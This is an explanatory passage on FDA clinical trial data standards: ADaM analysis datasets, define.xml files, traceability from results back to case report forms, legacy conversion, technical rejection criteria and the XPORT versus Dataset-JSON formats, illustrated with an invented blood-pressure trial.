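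Patient 103 has the largest fall in the table (-16), more than a third of the drug arm's total, but nobody measured her pressure at week 8. LOCF assumes that it stayed at 134 for the four weeks after her last visit, when she may have stopped taking the pill. A reviewer would want to recompute the result under other assumptions, and the DTYPE entry shows which row to change.

### Adverse events

Adverse events such as dizziness have no number to put in AVAL, so they need a different layout, the Occurrence Data Structure. Sponsors also use it for medical histories and other medicines patients take. Analysts usually count the patients who have a given record or term, according to a CDISC passage that PHUSE reproduces. The programming notes *Adam Metadata* explain that the adverse event dataset, ADAE, has one row for each event in each patient and no PARAM or AVAL. The sponsor adds the arm, age,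 sex and population flags from ADSL to the columns from AE.

A patient who felt dizzy on three occasions has three rows in ADAE but counts once in a table of patients with dizziness. Patients who had no adverse events do not appear in ADAE, so the number of patients in each arm has to come from ADSL. If patient 103 had dizziness and was the only one of the four patients on the drug with any adverse event, the table should show dizziness in 25 percent of them, but a program that took its denominator from ADAE would get 100 percent.

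Incomplete dates can affect these counts too, because many sponsors count only events that start or worsen after treatment begins. Patient 103 took her first dose on 3 March 2025 and remembered only that her dizziness began that month. If the sponsor fills in the missing day as 1 March, her dizziness comes before the drug and is left out of the table. If it fills in 3 March, the dizziness counts. A separate flag shows which parts of the date the sponsor filled in: D for the day alone, M for the month and day, and Y for the whole date. FDA wants sponsors to fill in only the dates that the analysis plan requires and to keep the original text, here "2025-03", in the analysis data.

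Analysis datasets also store dates as day counts so that programs can subtract them, but the starting date depends on the software. SAS counts from 1 January 1960 and R from 1 January 1970, so 3 March 2025 is 23,803 in SAS and 20,150 in R. The FDA asks sponsors to state the starting date in the reviewer's guide.

### The programs behind the numbers

The program that produces BP01's -8 could be very short. It selects the week 8 rows for systolic pressure in the intent-to-treat population, averages CHG in each arm and subtracts. Rerunning it would confirm only the arithmetic. The program that built ADVS contains the more important decisions, such as which reading counts as baseline and how to handle missed visits. This is a side effect of making data analysis-ready, because the more work the sponsor puts into the datasets, the less a reviewer can learn from the final step.

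It therefore matters that FDA asks for the source code of the programs that create the analysis datasets, as well as those that produce the primary and secondary efficacy results. FDA also asks for the code behind any additional information in section 14 of the drug's prescribing information, which describes the clinical studies to doctors. Sponsors may not send Windows executable files, such as .exe files.

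In its guide, FDA asks for the program that builds ADAE, but not for the programs that turn ADAE into adverse event tables. The request also does not mention section 6 of the prescribing information, where those figures normally appear. A reviewer can recount the patients from ADAE, but if the count differs from the sponsor's, the reviewer may have no program that shows why.

### Analyses that do not fit

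FDA says ADaM generally helps its reviewers but does not suit every analysis they need. The agency's examples are analyses of several dependent variables at once and correlations across several response variables. These are difficult because the BDS layout has one value in each row. Suppose a reviewer wants to know whether the BP01 patients with the largest falls in systolic pressure also had the largest falls in diastolic pressure, the lower of the two numbers in a reading. The two changes are in different rows of ADVS, and a program that correlates them normally needs them side by side. The reviewer would first have to rearrange the dataset, which is the kind of work ADaM is supposed to remove.

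FDA's remedy is for sponsors to supplement their ADaM datasets after talking to the division that will review the drug. An extra dataset with one row per patient and a column for each measurement would solve the problem in BP01. CDISC has a category for such cases, "ADaM Other", so the dataset could still conform to the standard. Checking software does not always handle these datasets well. Minjoe and Widel describe a tool that could find a column named PARAM, treat the dataset as a BDS dataset and report that AVAL is missing. The sponsor would then have to explain in the reviewer's guide why the error can be ignored.

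## Define files and the trail from a result back to the patient record

The code LOCF in patient 103's imputed week 8 row identifies only a general method, and there is more than one way to carry a reading forward. The sponsor states the exact rule in the define file (define.xml), a machine-readable description of every dataset, variable, code list and derivation. FDA considers this file "arguably the most important part" of a dataset submission. The agency lists poorly documented define files as a common deficiency and asks for complete detail, especially on derived variables.

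Each study has one define file for its tabulated data and another for its analysis data. Both are in XML, a text format that puts labeled tags around each piece of information so that programs can read it easily. XML is hard for people to read, so the FDA asks sponsors to include a style sheet, which lets a web browser display the file as tables.

### What a define file contains

CDISC's first specification for define.xml had sections for a list of datasets, definitions of their variables, code lists, computational algorithms and value-level metadata, which are definitions that apply to only some of a column's rows. Sponsors still supply all of these. They must also give an origin for every variable, according to Pinnacle 21's *Do's and Don'ts of Define.xml Webinar Q&A*. The origin shows how a value came to be in the dataset. CDISC (2025) defines five main types:

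| Origin | How the value arose | Example in BP01 |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | A person or an instrument observed and recorded it | The week 4 reading of 134 in VSORRES |
| Derived | An algorithm calculated it from other data | The change of -16 in CHG |
| Assigned | Someone designated it, for example from a look-up table | The preferred term "Dizziness" in AEDECOD |
| Predecessor | The sponsor copied it from another variable | SEX in ADVS, copied from ADSL |
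| Protocol | It is part of the study protocol | The planned visits in the trial design data |

Since version 2.1 of the standard, sponsors can also record whether the value came from the investigator, the sponsor, the patient or an outside vendor such as a laboratory. Cytel's *It's Time to Move, Time to Move to Define-XML 2.1* rates this the most significant change in that version. With the type alone, a blood pressure measured by a nurse and one measured by a patient at home would both appear as "Collected".

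Version 2.1 also lets a sponsor name a different standard for each dataset. In Quick's example, a study uses version 3.4 of the SDTM guide for its visits dataset and version 3.3 for everything else. CDISC published version 2.1 in May 2019, and Pinnacle 21's *Define-XML 2.1 Support* dates the FDA requirement to 15 March 2023. In the December 2025 edition of its own conformance guide, FDA states only a strong preference for "version 2.0 or later" and leaves the list of supported versions to a separate catalog.

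### A column whose meaning changes by row

Suppose the BP01 clinics also recorded pulse and weight. All three measurements would go into the same column of the VS dataset, VSORRES:

| Rows of VSORRES where VSTESTCD is | What the number means | Unit | Decimal places |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYSBP | Systolic blood pressure | mmHg | 0 |
| PULSE | Pulse rate | beats/min | 0 |
| WEIGHT | Body weight | kg | 1 |

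A single definition of VSORRES that covered every row would have to be something like "result of the measurement", which is too general to be much help. Value-level metadata gives each group of rows its own definition. According to PHUSE's *What is the Define File?*, sponsors need it whenever one definition can't describe all of a variable's rows. Formedix's *Define 2.0 What's New* shows two ways to display this metadata. A reader can look at one variable under each condition, as in the table above, or at the whole dataset under one condition, such as every column as it applies to weight.

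Rows can also differ in where their values came from. In ADVS, most values of AVAL are copied from readings in VS, but patient 103's week 8 value comes from an imputation rule. Quick describes a similar case in cancer trials, where FDA asks sponsors to add rows for questions that patients left unanswered. A sponsor can use value-level metadata to separate those rows from the ones that record patients' answers.

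### A fragment for BP01

This invented fragment covers two variables in ADVS. A real file would have many more entries, and each would have more attributes.

```xml
<ItemGroupDef OID="IG.ADVS" Name="ADVS" Purpose="Analysis"
    def:Structure="One record per subject, parameter and analysis visit">
  <ItemRef ItemOID="IT.ADVS.AVAL" Mandatory="No"/>
  <ItemRef ItemOID="IT.ADVS.DTYPE" Mandatory="No"/>
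</ItemGroupDef>

<ItemDef OID="IT.ADVS.AVAL" Name="AVAL" DataType="integer" Length="3">
  <def:ValueListRef ValueListOID="VL.AVAL"/>
</ItemDef>
<ItemDef OID="IT.ADVS.DTYPE" Name="DTYPE" DataType="text" Length="4">
  <CodeListRef CodeListOID="CL.DTYPE"/>
</ItemDef>

<CodeList OID="CL.DTYPE" Name="Derivation Type" DataType="text">
  <CodeListItem CodedValue="LOCF"><Decode><TranslatedText>
    Last Observation Carried Forward
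  </TranslatedText></Decode></CodeListItem>
</CodeList>

<def:ValueListDef OID="VL.AVAL">
  <ItemRef ItemOID="IT.AVAL.LOCF" Mandatory="Yes" MethodOID="MT.LOCF">
    <def:WhereClauseRef WhereClauseOID="WC.LOCF"/>
  </ItemRef>
</def:ValueListDef>
<def:WhereClauseDef OID="WC.LOCF">
  <RangeCheck def:ItemOID="IT.ADVS.DTYPE" Comparator="EQ" SoftHard="Soft">
    <CheckValue>LOCF</CheckValue>
  </RangeCheck>
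</def:WhereClauseDef>
<ItemDef OID="IT.AVAL.LOCF" Name="AVAL" DataType="integer" Length="3">
  <def:Origin Type="Derived" Source="Sponsor"/>
</ItemDef>

<MethodDef OID="MT.LOCF" Name="Week 8 imputation" Type="Imputation">
  <Description><TranslatedText>
    If the week 8 reading is missing, use the patient's latest
    earlier reading taken after the first dose.
  </TranslatedText></Description>
</MethodDef>
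```

The ItemGroupDef at the top defines the dataset, including what one row stands for, and lists its variables. Every entry has an identifier (OID) that other entries use to refer to it. The identifier for DTYPE leads to an ItemDef, which gives the variable's type and length and points to a code list that spells out LOCF.

The definition of AVAL points to a value list because AVAL does not have the same source in every row. The entry shown here covers the imputed rows, which its WhereClauseDef selects with the condition that DTYPE equals LOCF. Their origin is "Derived", and the MethodOID points to the rule at the bottom. A full file would have another entry for the observed rows, with the origin "Predecessor" and a reference to the VS column that the sponsor copied.

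The rule in this fragment allows only readings taken after the first dose, so a patient who dropped out before week 4 would have no week 8 value. If it also allowed the baseline reading, the same patient would count as having had no change. Either rule could be called LOCF, so the exact wording matters. The rule is also written in plain English, so software can display it but can't run it. A reviewer who wants to know whether the sponsor followed it has to read the program.

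### The annotated form and the reviewer's guides

A define file describes the data the sponsor submitted. It does not show the form the clinic filled in, and it has little room for the sponsor's reasons. Sponsors provide both in other documents.

The annotated case report form is a PDF of the blank form, on which the sponsor has marked the variable that holds each answer. Beside the box for systolic pressure, the note might read "VSORRES where VSTESTCD = SYSBP". The define file gives the form's page number for each collected variable, so a reviewer can go from the variable to the question and see the wording and answer options that the clinic saw. Results from a central laboratory need no page number. PHUSE's *Data Submission* (2025), a set of answers to sponsors' questions, advises adding the electronic forms that patients fill in themselves.

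The form can also show what a clinic recorded but the sponsor left out of the datasets. The define file would have no entry for such data, but FDA wants the field on the form marked "NOT SUBMITTED" and the reason given in a reviewer's guide.

Code lists can leave a similar gap. According to CDISC guidelines that PHUSE quotes, there is no definitive rule on whether a code list should contain every possible answer or only those that occur in the data. Suppose all the adverse events in BP01 were mild and the code list for severity contains only "MILD". A reviewer could not tell from the define file whether the clinics could have chosen "severe", but could find out from the form.

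Sponsors write the reviewer's guides for people to read. In the study data reviewer's guide, which covers the tabulated data, the sponsor explains things like custom domains and broken conformance rules, and helps the reviewer relate the data to the study report. If some people enrolled in a trial twice, FDA recommends a table that matches each person's SUBJIDs to their single USUBJID.

The analysis data reviewer's guide serves the same purpose for the ADaM datasets. It repeats a little of the protocol, the analysis plan, the study report and the define file so that a reviewer has one place to start. FDA wants imputation methods explained in both the guide and the define file. For BP01, the define file would contain the LOCF rule, and the guide could add that the rule affected one patient out of eight and that she was on the drug. FDA still expects the define file to be complete, even if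 the guide is good.

Because these documents overlap, they can contradict each other. Quick gives the example of the MedDRA version, which appears in the define file, the guide, the datasets and the study report, and which sponsors often update during a trial. Discrepancies can raise questions about data quality and delay the review.

### From -8 back to the form

A reviewer who wants to know where BP01's reported difference of -8 came from can follow it back in five steps:

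| Where the reviewer looks | What is there | What leads to the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Results table in the study report | A difference of -8, from average changes of -11 and -3 | The program for the table, which averages CHG in ADVS |
| Patient 103's week 8 row in ADVS | AVAL 134, CHG -16, DTYPE LOCF | The define file's entry for rows with LOCF |
| Method in the define file | The rule to use the latest earlier reading after the first dose | The row number in the same ADVS row, VSSEQ 2 |
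| Patient 103's row 2 in VS | 134 mmHg at week 4, on 31 March 2025 | The origin "Collected", with a page number |
| Annotated case report form | The box for systolic pressure | The patient's own form and chart |

The annotated form is blank, so the reviewer learns from it only which box the 134 came from.

The trail also skips the record of the missed visit. The imputed row points to row 2 in VS, the source of the 134, not to row 3, where the sponsor recorded week 8 as NOT DONE. To learn why patient 103 had no reading, a reviewer must find row 3 separately and then check the disposition data for her reason for leaving.

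### Rules and row numbers

The method in the define file applies to every imputed row, a kind of link CDISC calls metadata traceability. VSSEQ identifies one row in the source data, and CDISC calls that link data point traceability. Sponsors can provide either one alone, but a reviewer is better off with both.

Suppose a nurse measured patient 103 twice at week 4 and got 134 and then 140. A reviewer with only the rule would have to guess whether the sponsor took "latest" to mean the latest visit or the latest minute. With VSSEQ, the reviewer can see which row the sponsor used for this patient, but not whether the sponsor made the same choice for everyone else. The reviewer can also check VSSEQ against the rule. If VSSEQ points to a baseline reading, which the rule excludes, either the data or the documentation is wrong.

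Row numbers are less useful when one value comes from several rows. If a patient's baseline is the average of two readings, a single VSSEQ cannot identify both. The sponsor can keep the two readings as rows in ADVS next to the average so the reviewer can see the inputs, but must still explain the calculation in the define file. To help with both kinds of tracing, FDA asks sponsors to copy the SDTM variables used in a derivation into the ADaM dataset when practical.

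Sponsors have no settled model for all this. CDISC has published guidelines for submitting ADaM metadata, but PHUSE points out that FDA evaluated them and, in its October 2024 guide, listed them among documents that did not fit the agency's current needs. FDA advised sponsors to ask the review division.

### What FDA uses the trail for

FDA gives four uses for traceability:

- **To understand how the sponsor built the analysis datasets.** In BP01, this includes finding out why patient 103 has a week 8 row.
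- **To find the observations and algorithms behind a derived variable.** Her change of -16 comes from the readings of 150 and 134 and the LOCF rule.
- **To understand how the sponsor calculated a confidence interval or p-value.** These measures of uncertainty depend on the statistical method as well as the data, so the reviewer needs the analysis plan or program too.
- **To relate counts in the report to the underlying data.** If a table shows one patient with dizziness on the drug, the reviewer should be able to find out which one.

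The FDA warns that its review may suffer if a reviewer cannot trace the data from collection to analysis. It recommends that sponsors adopt SDTM before a trial starts and collect data on standard forms, such as those in CDASH, CDISC's standard for data collection. It also suggests providing a diagram of how the data move from the clinic to the agency.

### Converting old data

FDA uses the term "legacy data" for study data in non-standard formats that it has never supported. Sponsors can convert such data to SDTM and ADaM later, but FDA reviewers have found that establishing traceability is "one of the most problematic issues" in any conversion.

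The basic trouble is that the number in the study report came from the old files, and the new ones had no part in producing it. Where the trail breaks depends on what the sponsor converts:

| What the sponsor does | Where the reviewer is likely to lose the trail |
|---|---|
| Converts the tabulated data to SDTM and leaves the analysis data in the old format | Between SDTM and the old analysis data |
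| Converts the tabulated data and the analysis data separately | Between SDTM and ADaM, and between ADaM and the report |
| Converts the tabulated data to SDTM and then builds ADaM from it | Between ADaM and the report |

The last approach links the new datasets to each other properly, but FDA's main concern is that the report's tables may not follow from them. With all three approaches, a reviewer may also struggle to find a form field in the converted data unless the sponsor annotates the form again.

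Suppose BP01 was an old trial, and its analysis file listed patient 103's week 8 reading as 134 without marking it as an estimate. Years later, a programmer builds ADVS from the converted VS data, finds no week 8 reading for her, and leaves her out. The average change on the drug becomes -9.3 instead of -11, and the difference from placebo becomes -6.3 instead of -8. A reviewer would see that the report and the data don't match but could not tell why, and might suspect an error in the original analysis. Both calculations are arithmetically correct, but the rule used to estimate the 134 is missing.

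FDA does not prescribe a conversion method, but it recommends that sponsors include a conversion plan and a report in the study data reviewer's guide. The plan describes the old data and the intended process. The report gives the results, the problems the sponsor solved and those still open. If the sponsor submits the old datasets, FDA also wants two sets of annotations on the case report form, one for the old variables and one for SDTM.

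The sponsor should explain any data it could not convert, such as answers recorded in an incompatible terminology. FDA may need the old files as well as the new ones. In the BP01 example, a reviewer with the old analysis file could at least see that it contained a week 8 value for patient 103 and ask the sponsor where the value came from.

### The last step, from dataset to table

Even in a new trial, the step from ADVS to the reported -8 is harder to follow than the others, because the reviewer has to read a program to learn which rows went into the table. To make this step easier to follow, CDISC released an extension to the define file in 2015 called analysis results metadata. According to ICON's *Analysis results metadata* (2018), the extension links selected results to the datasets, variables and methods used to produce them, and to the reasons for the analysis.

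The entry for the -8 would name ADVS and CHG and give the conditions that select the week 8 rows for systolic pressure in the intent-to-treat population. CDISC has fixed terms for the purpose of an analysis and the reason for it. For the -8, the purpose would be "primary outcome measure" and the reason "specified in SAP" (the statistical analysis plan). Another permitted reason is "data driven", for an analysis prompted by a finding in the data. A reviewer has good cause to treat such a result more cautiously, but might not recognize it from the table alone.

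SAS reproduces a technical guide, apparently from Japan's drug regulator, in which the agency prefers the metadata to include the table's number and title, the name of the analysis program and an extract of its code. A reviewer could then go from a table to the relevant lines of code without searching the programs folder.

According to the *Analysis Results Standard Document*, this metadata is not based on a formal model, and sponsors write it after they have produced the results, which gives them one more document to prepare. The results usually remain in PDF files, which software cannot easily read. *Why we should respect analysis results as data* (2022) proposes treating each result as data that a sponsor would "calculate once, use many times".

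CDISC's newer Analysis Results Standard is an attempt to do this. It is a formal model of the analyses and their results, and sponsors are meant to use it to generate machine-readable results automatically. Version 1.0 was out by 2024, when Akiya (2024), in *Explore in CDISC ARS by a Linked Data lover*, presented an explanation of it. In the related format that Atorus Research's *Analysis Results Data* describes, each row holds one statistic for one group. BP01's main result might look like this:

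| Analysis | Group | Statistic | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in systolic pressure at week 8 | Drug | Mean | -11 |
| Change in systolic pressure at week 8 | Placebo | Mean | -3 |
| Change in systolic pressure at week 8 | Drug minus placebo | Difference in means | -8 |

Atorus Research's software can turn a finished table into rows like these and rebuild the table from them. A reviewer's program could then compare the sponsor's -8 with its own result without anyone copying numbers from a PDF.

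FDA does not appear to require any of this. Its December 2025 instructions for define files do not mention analysis results metadata, and its June 2026 data standards plan lists no project on the Analysis Results Standard. The plan covers only projects that already have funding and staff, so FDA could still take up the standard later.

Some FDA reviewers do want the information, however. One sponsor told PHUSE that the agency had requested a table of the outputs from the sponsor's pivotal trials, with hyperlinks to the code and main ADaM datasets for each output. PHUSE replied in February 2023 that such requests were uncommon. It suggested putting the links in the analysis data reviewer's guide, or in a separate list of programs if the request came after submission.

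## The binding requirement and the checks on arrival

The FDA can only ask sponsors for links between their tables and code, but it can require SDTM, ADaM and define files for most trials that have begun since late 2016. A 2012 law lets it set the format of drug applications through a guidance document.

### How a guidance document became binding

FDA normally uses guidance documents to explain its current thinking on how companies can comply with the law. Its regulations do not let it create legal duties through guidance, so the documents usually include a standard statement that their contents are recommendations.

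Congress made an exception in the Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act, signed on 9 July 2012. The act added section 745A to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the main US law on medicines. Section 745A(a) requires sponsors to submit INDs, NDAs, BLAs and ANDAs electronically, in a format that FDA specifies in guidance. The requirement can take effect no earlier than 24 months after FDA issues the final guidance. FDA expected some sponsors to need that time to buy new software and train staff.

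FDA released a revised draft on study data in February 2014 and took comments until May. It announced the final text on 18 December 2014 in a Federal Register notice, *Providing Regulatory Submissions in Electronic Format* (2014). In the current edition, *Providing Regulatory Submissions in Electronic Format* (2021), FDA leaves out its usual statement that guidance is not binding, because that statement is "not an accurate description of the effects of this guidance". The words "must" and "required" mark the parts with legal force. FDA has revised the text twice, mainly to clarify which products are exempt and when new versions become compulsory, but the basic duty has not changed.

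FDA's binding guidance requires BP01's sponsor to use SDTM. The guidance also incorporates the conformance guide by reference, but that guide does not bind sponsors, so FDA only recommends leaving the treatment arm blank for a volunteer who failed screening. A sponsor that entered "Screen Failure" would not break the law, but it might have to explain the entry to a reviewer.

### Which studies the rule covers

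The deadline depends on the kind of study, the kind of application and which part of the FDA receives the application. The Center for Drug Evaluation and Research (CDER) handles most drugs, and the Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research (CBER) handles products such as vaccines. A commercial IND is a request to test a product that a company intends to sell.

| Study | Application | The rule covers studies that started after |
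|---|---|---|
| Human trial | NDA, BLA or ANDA | 17 December 2016 |
| Human trial | Commercial IND | 17 December 2017 |
| Animal study sent to CDER | NDA, BLA or ANDA | 17 December 2016 |
| Animal study sent to CDER | Commercial IND | 17 December 2017 |
| Animal study sent to CBER | Any of the four | 15 March 2023 |

A human trial starts with the first informed consent from someone who enrolled. The volunteer who went home from BP01 after screening did not enroll, so her consent does not set the start date, even if she signed first. An animal study starts when its director signs the protocol.

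The date of the application makes no difference. If the first participant in a trial consented on 10 December 2016, the sponsor could submit the data in an old format even if the trial ran for another five years. One application can therefore contain data in both old and standardized formats. The rule also covers new studies that a sponsor adds to an old application, according to FDA's *Study Data for Submission to CDER and CBER*.

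Most sponsors of new drugs had already switched by the first deadline. *Study Data Standards in eCTD* (Fitzmartin, Hussong and colleagues, 2016) reports that 76 percent of NDA study data was in SDTM in fiscal 2016, although that count included data that only resembled SDTM.

Noncommercial INDs are exempt. They include emergency requests to give a patient an unapproved drug and trials that a doctor runs independently. FDA also does not require SDTM and ADaM for some pilot studies and failed studies in generic drug applications.

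During the COVID-19 emergency, FDA let companies ask to start human trials of COVID-19 products without first putting their animal data into SEND, the counterpart of SDTM for animal studies. They still had to supply SEND data when they applied to sell the product. The exception lasted until 7 November 2023, about six months after the emergency ended.

A sponsor can request a waiver only to use a different version of a standard, usually one that FDA supported in the past. FDA does not grant waivers for data that follow no supported standard. The sponsor emails the request with its reasons and proposed alternative, ideally while it is still planning the study. FDA generally aims to answer within 30 days.

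### The Data Standards Catalog and its March deadlines

FDA lists the acceptable standards in a separate document, the Data Standards Catalog. The Catalog covers file formats, data standards such as SDTM and ADaM, and controlled terminologies such as MedDRA. For each one, it gives the dates when FDA's support and any requirement begin and end. "Support" means that FDA has the processes and technology to receive, process, review and archive data in that form. In its binding guidance, FDA requires sponsors to follow the Catalog.

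The Catalog in force when a study starts determines which standards the sponsor must use. If it lists several versions of a standard, the sponsor can choose among them, though FDA encourages the latest.

FDA adds a new version in steps. It announces its support in the Federal Register, and sponsors may use the version from that day. The next 15 March is the "transition date", which starts a waiting period of 12 months for an update to an existing standard or 24 months for an entirely new one. FDA illustrates this with an invented case:

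| Step | Update to an existing standard | Entirely new standard |
|---|---|---|
| The standards body releases it | 15 February 2024 | 15 February 2024 |
| FDA announces support | 6 May 2025 | 6 May 2025 |
| Transition date | 15 March 2026 | 15 March 2026 |
| Compulsory for studies that start after | 15 March 2027 | 15 March 2028 |

Because requirements for updates take effect only on 15 March, the notice period ranges from about 12 months to almost 24, depending on when FDA publishes its announcement. Real updates can take longer than the one in the example. Version 2.1 of the define file standard became a requirement almost four years after it was published.

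FDA then has to wait for the trials to finish. If a three-year trial starts just before a new version becomes compulsory, its data will reach FDA more than three years later and may still be in the older version. Sponsors can therefore keep to one version throughout a trial, but reviewers need software that can handle several.

### What FDA's software checks first

FDA's receiving system checks each submission automatically before a reviewer sees it. The most important checks on study data are the technical rejection criteria. Chen and Crandall (2021), in *FDA Conformance Analysis and Upcoming Implementation of Technical Rejection Criteria*, set out four rules, which the software applies in this order:

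| Rule | What the software looks for | How BP01 could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1789 | Every study file appears in a study tagging file, an index that lists a study's files and labels each by type | The sponsor adds a laboratory dataset late and forgets to list it |
| 1734 | The trial summary dataset, ts.xpt, is present, with a valid start date and a study identifier that matches the index | The start date is 2025-02, with no day |
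| 1735 | The standard datasets and define files have the correct labels in the index | The sponsor labels define.xml as a dataset |
| 1736 | The tabulated data include DM and a define file, and the analysis data include ADSL and a define file | The sponsor leaves out ADSL |

An error under any of these rules is enough for FDA to reject the submission. The last two apply only if the trial summary shows that the study started after the deadline. (In version 4.0 of the eCTD, which FDA began accepting for new applications in September 2024, keywords replace the tagging file and the rules have different numbers.)

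Even an old trial needs a trial summary if the sponsor submits any datasets for it. The sponsor can use a simplified four-column version that does little more than identify the study and give its start date. Without that date, the software could not distinguish an old trial from a new one whose sponsor had ignored the rule.

These checks also help reviewers find studies and load their data. According to FDA's *Study Data Technical Rejection Criteria* (2022), reviewers may be unable to find a file that is missing from the index. With a trial summary, they can search for a study by its details and link it to its entry in ClinicalTrials.gov, the public registry of trials. With correct labels, software can load the datasets into FDA's analysis programs automatically.

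The four rules check whether certain files are present and correctly labeled, and the software can apply them while reading very little of the data. BP01 would pass even with a stray zero in patient 103's identifier in the adverse event data. It would also pass without ADVS, the dataset behind its main result, because rule 1736 requires only DM, ADSL and the define files.

FDA does not apply the checks in rules 1734 to 1736 to human trials in commercial INDs, although the legal requirement covers those trials. It also does not apply them to the section of an application for analyses that combine several studies.

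### Checks on the content

The next checks are on the data themselves, and FDA expects sponsors to run them before submission. CDISC publishes conformance rules for its own standards. FDA adds business rules, which set out what reviewers need from the data, and validator rules, which describe how the agency checks for it. FDA's *Study Data Standards Resources* dates the current business rules to May 2019 and the validator rules to December 2022.

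A failure here does not lead to automatic rejection. The sponsor should either correct the data or explain any meaningful discrepancy in the reviewer's guide. An explanation is enough for impossible dates that can no longer be corrected, but the sponsor should remove the extra zero in BP01-0103, which is easy to fix. A rule that every patient in AE must also appear in DM would catch the zero. Data that pass every rule may still be inadequate, and FDA warns sponsors not to treat CDISC's conformance criteria as the sole test.

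If study data do not conform to the required standards, FDA can refuse to file an NDA or BLA, or refuse to receive an ANDA. Either refusal means that FDA will not begin reviewing the application. Fitzmartin and colleagues told sponsors in 2016 that FDA did not want to do this over data formats and would set up automatic rejection instead. Automatic rejection is milder for the sponsor, which gets an electronic notice of the error and can send a corrected submission.

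The possible outcomes for BP01 would be:

| Problem | Likely consequence |
|---|---|
| The trial summary dataset is missing | FDA's software rejects the submission |
| DM, ADSL and the define files are in order, but the vital signs data are in the sponsor's own layout | The submission passes the automatic checks, but FDA may refuse to file the application |
| AE has a faulty patient identifier | The sponsor should correct it, and may have to resubmit the data if FDA finds it first |
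| A clinic recorded impossible dates that nobody can correct | The sponsor explains them in the reviewer's guide |

### How many submissions failed

RAPS reported that FDA first published the rejection criteria in 2016 and promised 30 days' notice before enforcing them. CDER and CBER sent sponsors warnings from 15 March 2021 and began rejecting submissions on 15 September 2021, almost five years after the criteria first appeared.

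Before that, Chen and Crandall applied rules 1734 and 1736 to everything CDER had received in 2020 to see how much would have failed. They counted submissions with study data in the sections that the rules cover:

| Application | Submissions | Failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANDA | 635 | 175 | 27.6% |
| BLA | 268 | 90 | 33.6% |
| NDA | 693 | 271 | 39.1% |
| Commercial IND | 1,907 | 1,086 | 56.9% |
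| All | 3,503 | 1,622 | 46.3% |

The overall failure rate depends heavily on which submissions are counted. The 1,622 failures were 29.7 percent of submissions with any study data, and 0.7 percent of all 232,372 submissions, most of which had none. The 46.3 percent figure is the most relevant to the effect of the rules, though it could be an undercount because it leaves out the other two rules.

In the same sections, 56 percent of animal studies failed, compared with 24 percent of human trials. The usual fault was minor: the sponsor had not supplied a trial summary file, which identifies the study and its start date. Among 1,140 studies that failed rule 1734 in early 2021, 85 percent lacked this file, and most of those were animal studies for which the sponsor had sent a report but no datasets. The failure rates are therefore weak evidence about whether reviewers could use the data they did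 receive.

Sponsors seem to have responded quickly once rejection was a real threat. In the month before rejections began, FDA found errors in more than 40 percent of animal studies, in both INDs and NDAs. In each of the next six months, the rate was below 18 percent. A missing trial summary remained the most common reason for rejection throughout the first year, according to slides from PharmaSUG (2022), a conference for programmers in the drug industry.

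FDA's latest figures measure something else. In FDA's *CBER-CDER Data Standards Program 2025 Annual Assessment* (2026), the agency counts how many submissions used the eCTD in fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025):

| Center | Submissions | eCTD | Other electronic | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDER | 429,879 | 84% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| CBER | 46,827 | 76% | 23% | 1% |

Among the types of application that must use the eCTD, CDER's rate was close to 100 percent. CBER's figures include submissions that may use other formats. But a valid eCTD can contain no study data, or data that break the SDTM rules. In 2020, only about 2 percent of CDER's submissions had any study data. The assessment doesn't give a failure rate for the technical rejection criteria, so it can't be used to tell whether that rate has fallen from 46.3 percent.

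### The required file format and its limits

Sponsors must submit each dataset as its own SAS XPORT version 5 file. The format limits variable names to 8 characters and labels for variables and datasets to 40.

FDA also wants names and labels to use only basic ASCII characters, which are unaccented English letters, digits and common punctuation. It advises against accented letters and other scripts in the data themselves, because some software displays them wrongly or cuts the text short. FDA gives "Parkinson's" as an example of a label to avoid, because a program could mistake the unpaired apostrophe for the start of a quotation.

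The format also wastes space. Each text column has a fixed width, so a short entry takes up as much room as a long one. If the longest USUBJID in a study has 18 characters, FDA wants the column to be 18 characters wide rather than 200. In a dataset with 10 million rows, that change would save about 1.8 gigabytes. Compression would also save space, but FDA does not accept compressed XPORT files.

When a dataset is larger than 5 gigabytes, the sponsor should split it into smaller ones and submit both the pieces and the whole. A reviewer who loaded only one piece would miss some of the data, so the sponsor also has to explain the split in the reviewer's guide.

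### Dataset-JSON

CDISC's proposed replacement, Dataset-JSON, stores the same rows and columns in JSON, a text format that most programming languages can read. A guest column in the trade publication Clinical Leader (2026) makes the industry's case for it. Dataset-JSON removes the eight-character limit on names, can hold any alphabet and takes up less space. When the columnist converted one laboratory dataset, it shrank by about three quarters, from 2,699 to 640 kilobytes. If larger files shrank as much, sponsors could avoid splitting many of them. But one dataset is little evidence for that, because the saving depends on how much empty space the original contains.

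A pilot that CDISC, PHUSE and FDA ran in 2023 and 2024 showed that the format could directly replace XPORT in submissions, according to the same column. FDA's resources page is more cautious, describing early results as indicating "potential use as a replacement for XPT v5". In April 2025 the agency requested public comments by 9 June on the benefits, risks and technical problems of switching formats, as PolicyRisk's *FDA Mulls JSON Overhaul for Drug Data Submissions* (2025) reported.

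CDER then ran a larger test with volunteers from industry, using five clinical and three nonclinical studies. For each study, the volunteers submitted the original XPORT files, the same data converted to Dataset-JSON, and that version converted back to XPORT. The test was meant to confirm that FDA could receive all three and that the data were still intact. FDA reported in June 2026 that Dataset-JSON "does not demonstrate superiority over existing processes" and that adopting it too early could make reviewers and analysts less productive.

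FDA's one-paragraph summary of the test does not include file sizes or processing times, or explain what would have slowed reviewers down. The test was also poorly designed to detect the format's main advantages. The data started out as XPORT files, so they already had short names and had lost anything XPORT could not store. Converting them could show whether Dataset-JSON was safe, but could reveal little about whether longer names or other alphabets would help anyone.

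Still, FDA has a reasonable case for waiting. Its reviewers already have programs that read XPORT, and a new format would have to save them enough effort to justify replacing those programs. The *Clinical Leader* column, published the same month as FDA's conclusion, called the direction of change clear, but FDA has not committed to a change. It plans to take part in more tests but has set no dates, and XPORT is still required.

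### New versions and hospital records

In 2025 FDA also assessed the next versions of CDISC's standards: SDTM 3.0, version 4.0 of the SDTM implementation guide, and version 3.0 of both ADaM and its implementation guide. Cytel reports a hope that the new SDTM guide's layout for non-standard variables will also make it easier to adopt a format like Dataset-JSON.

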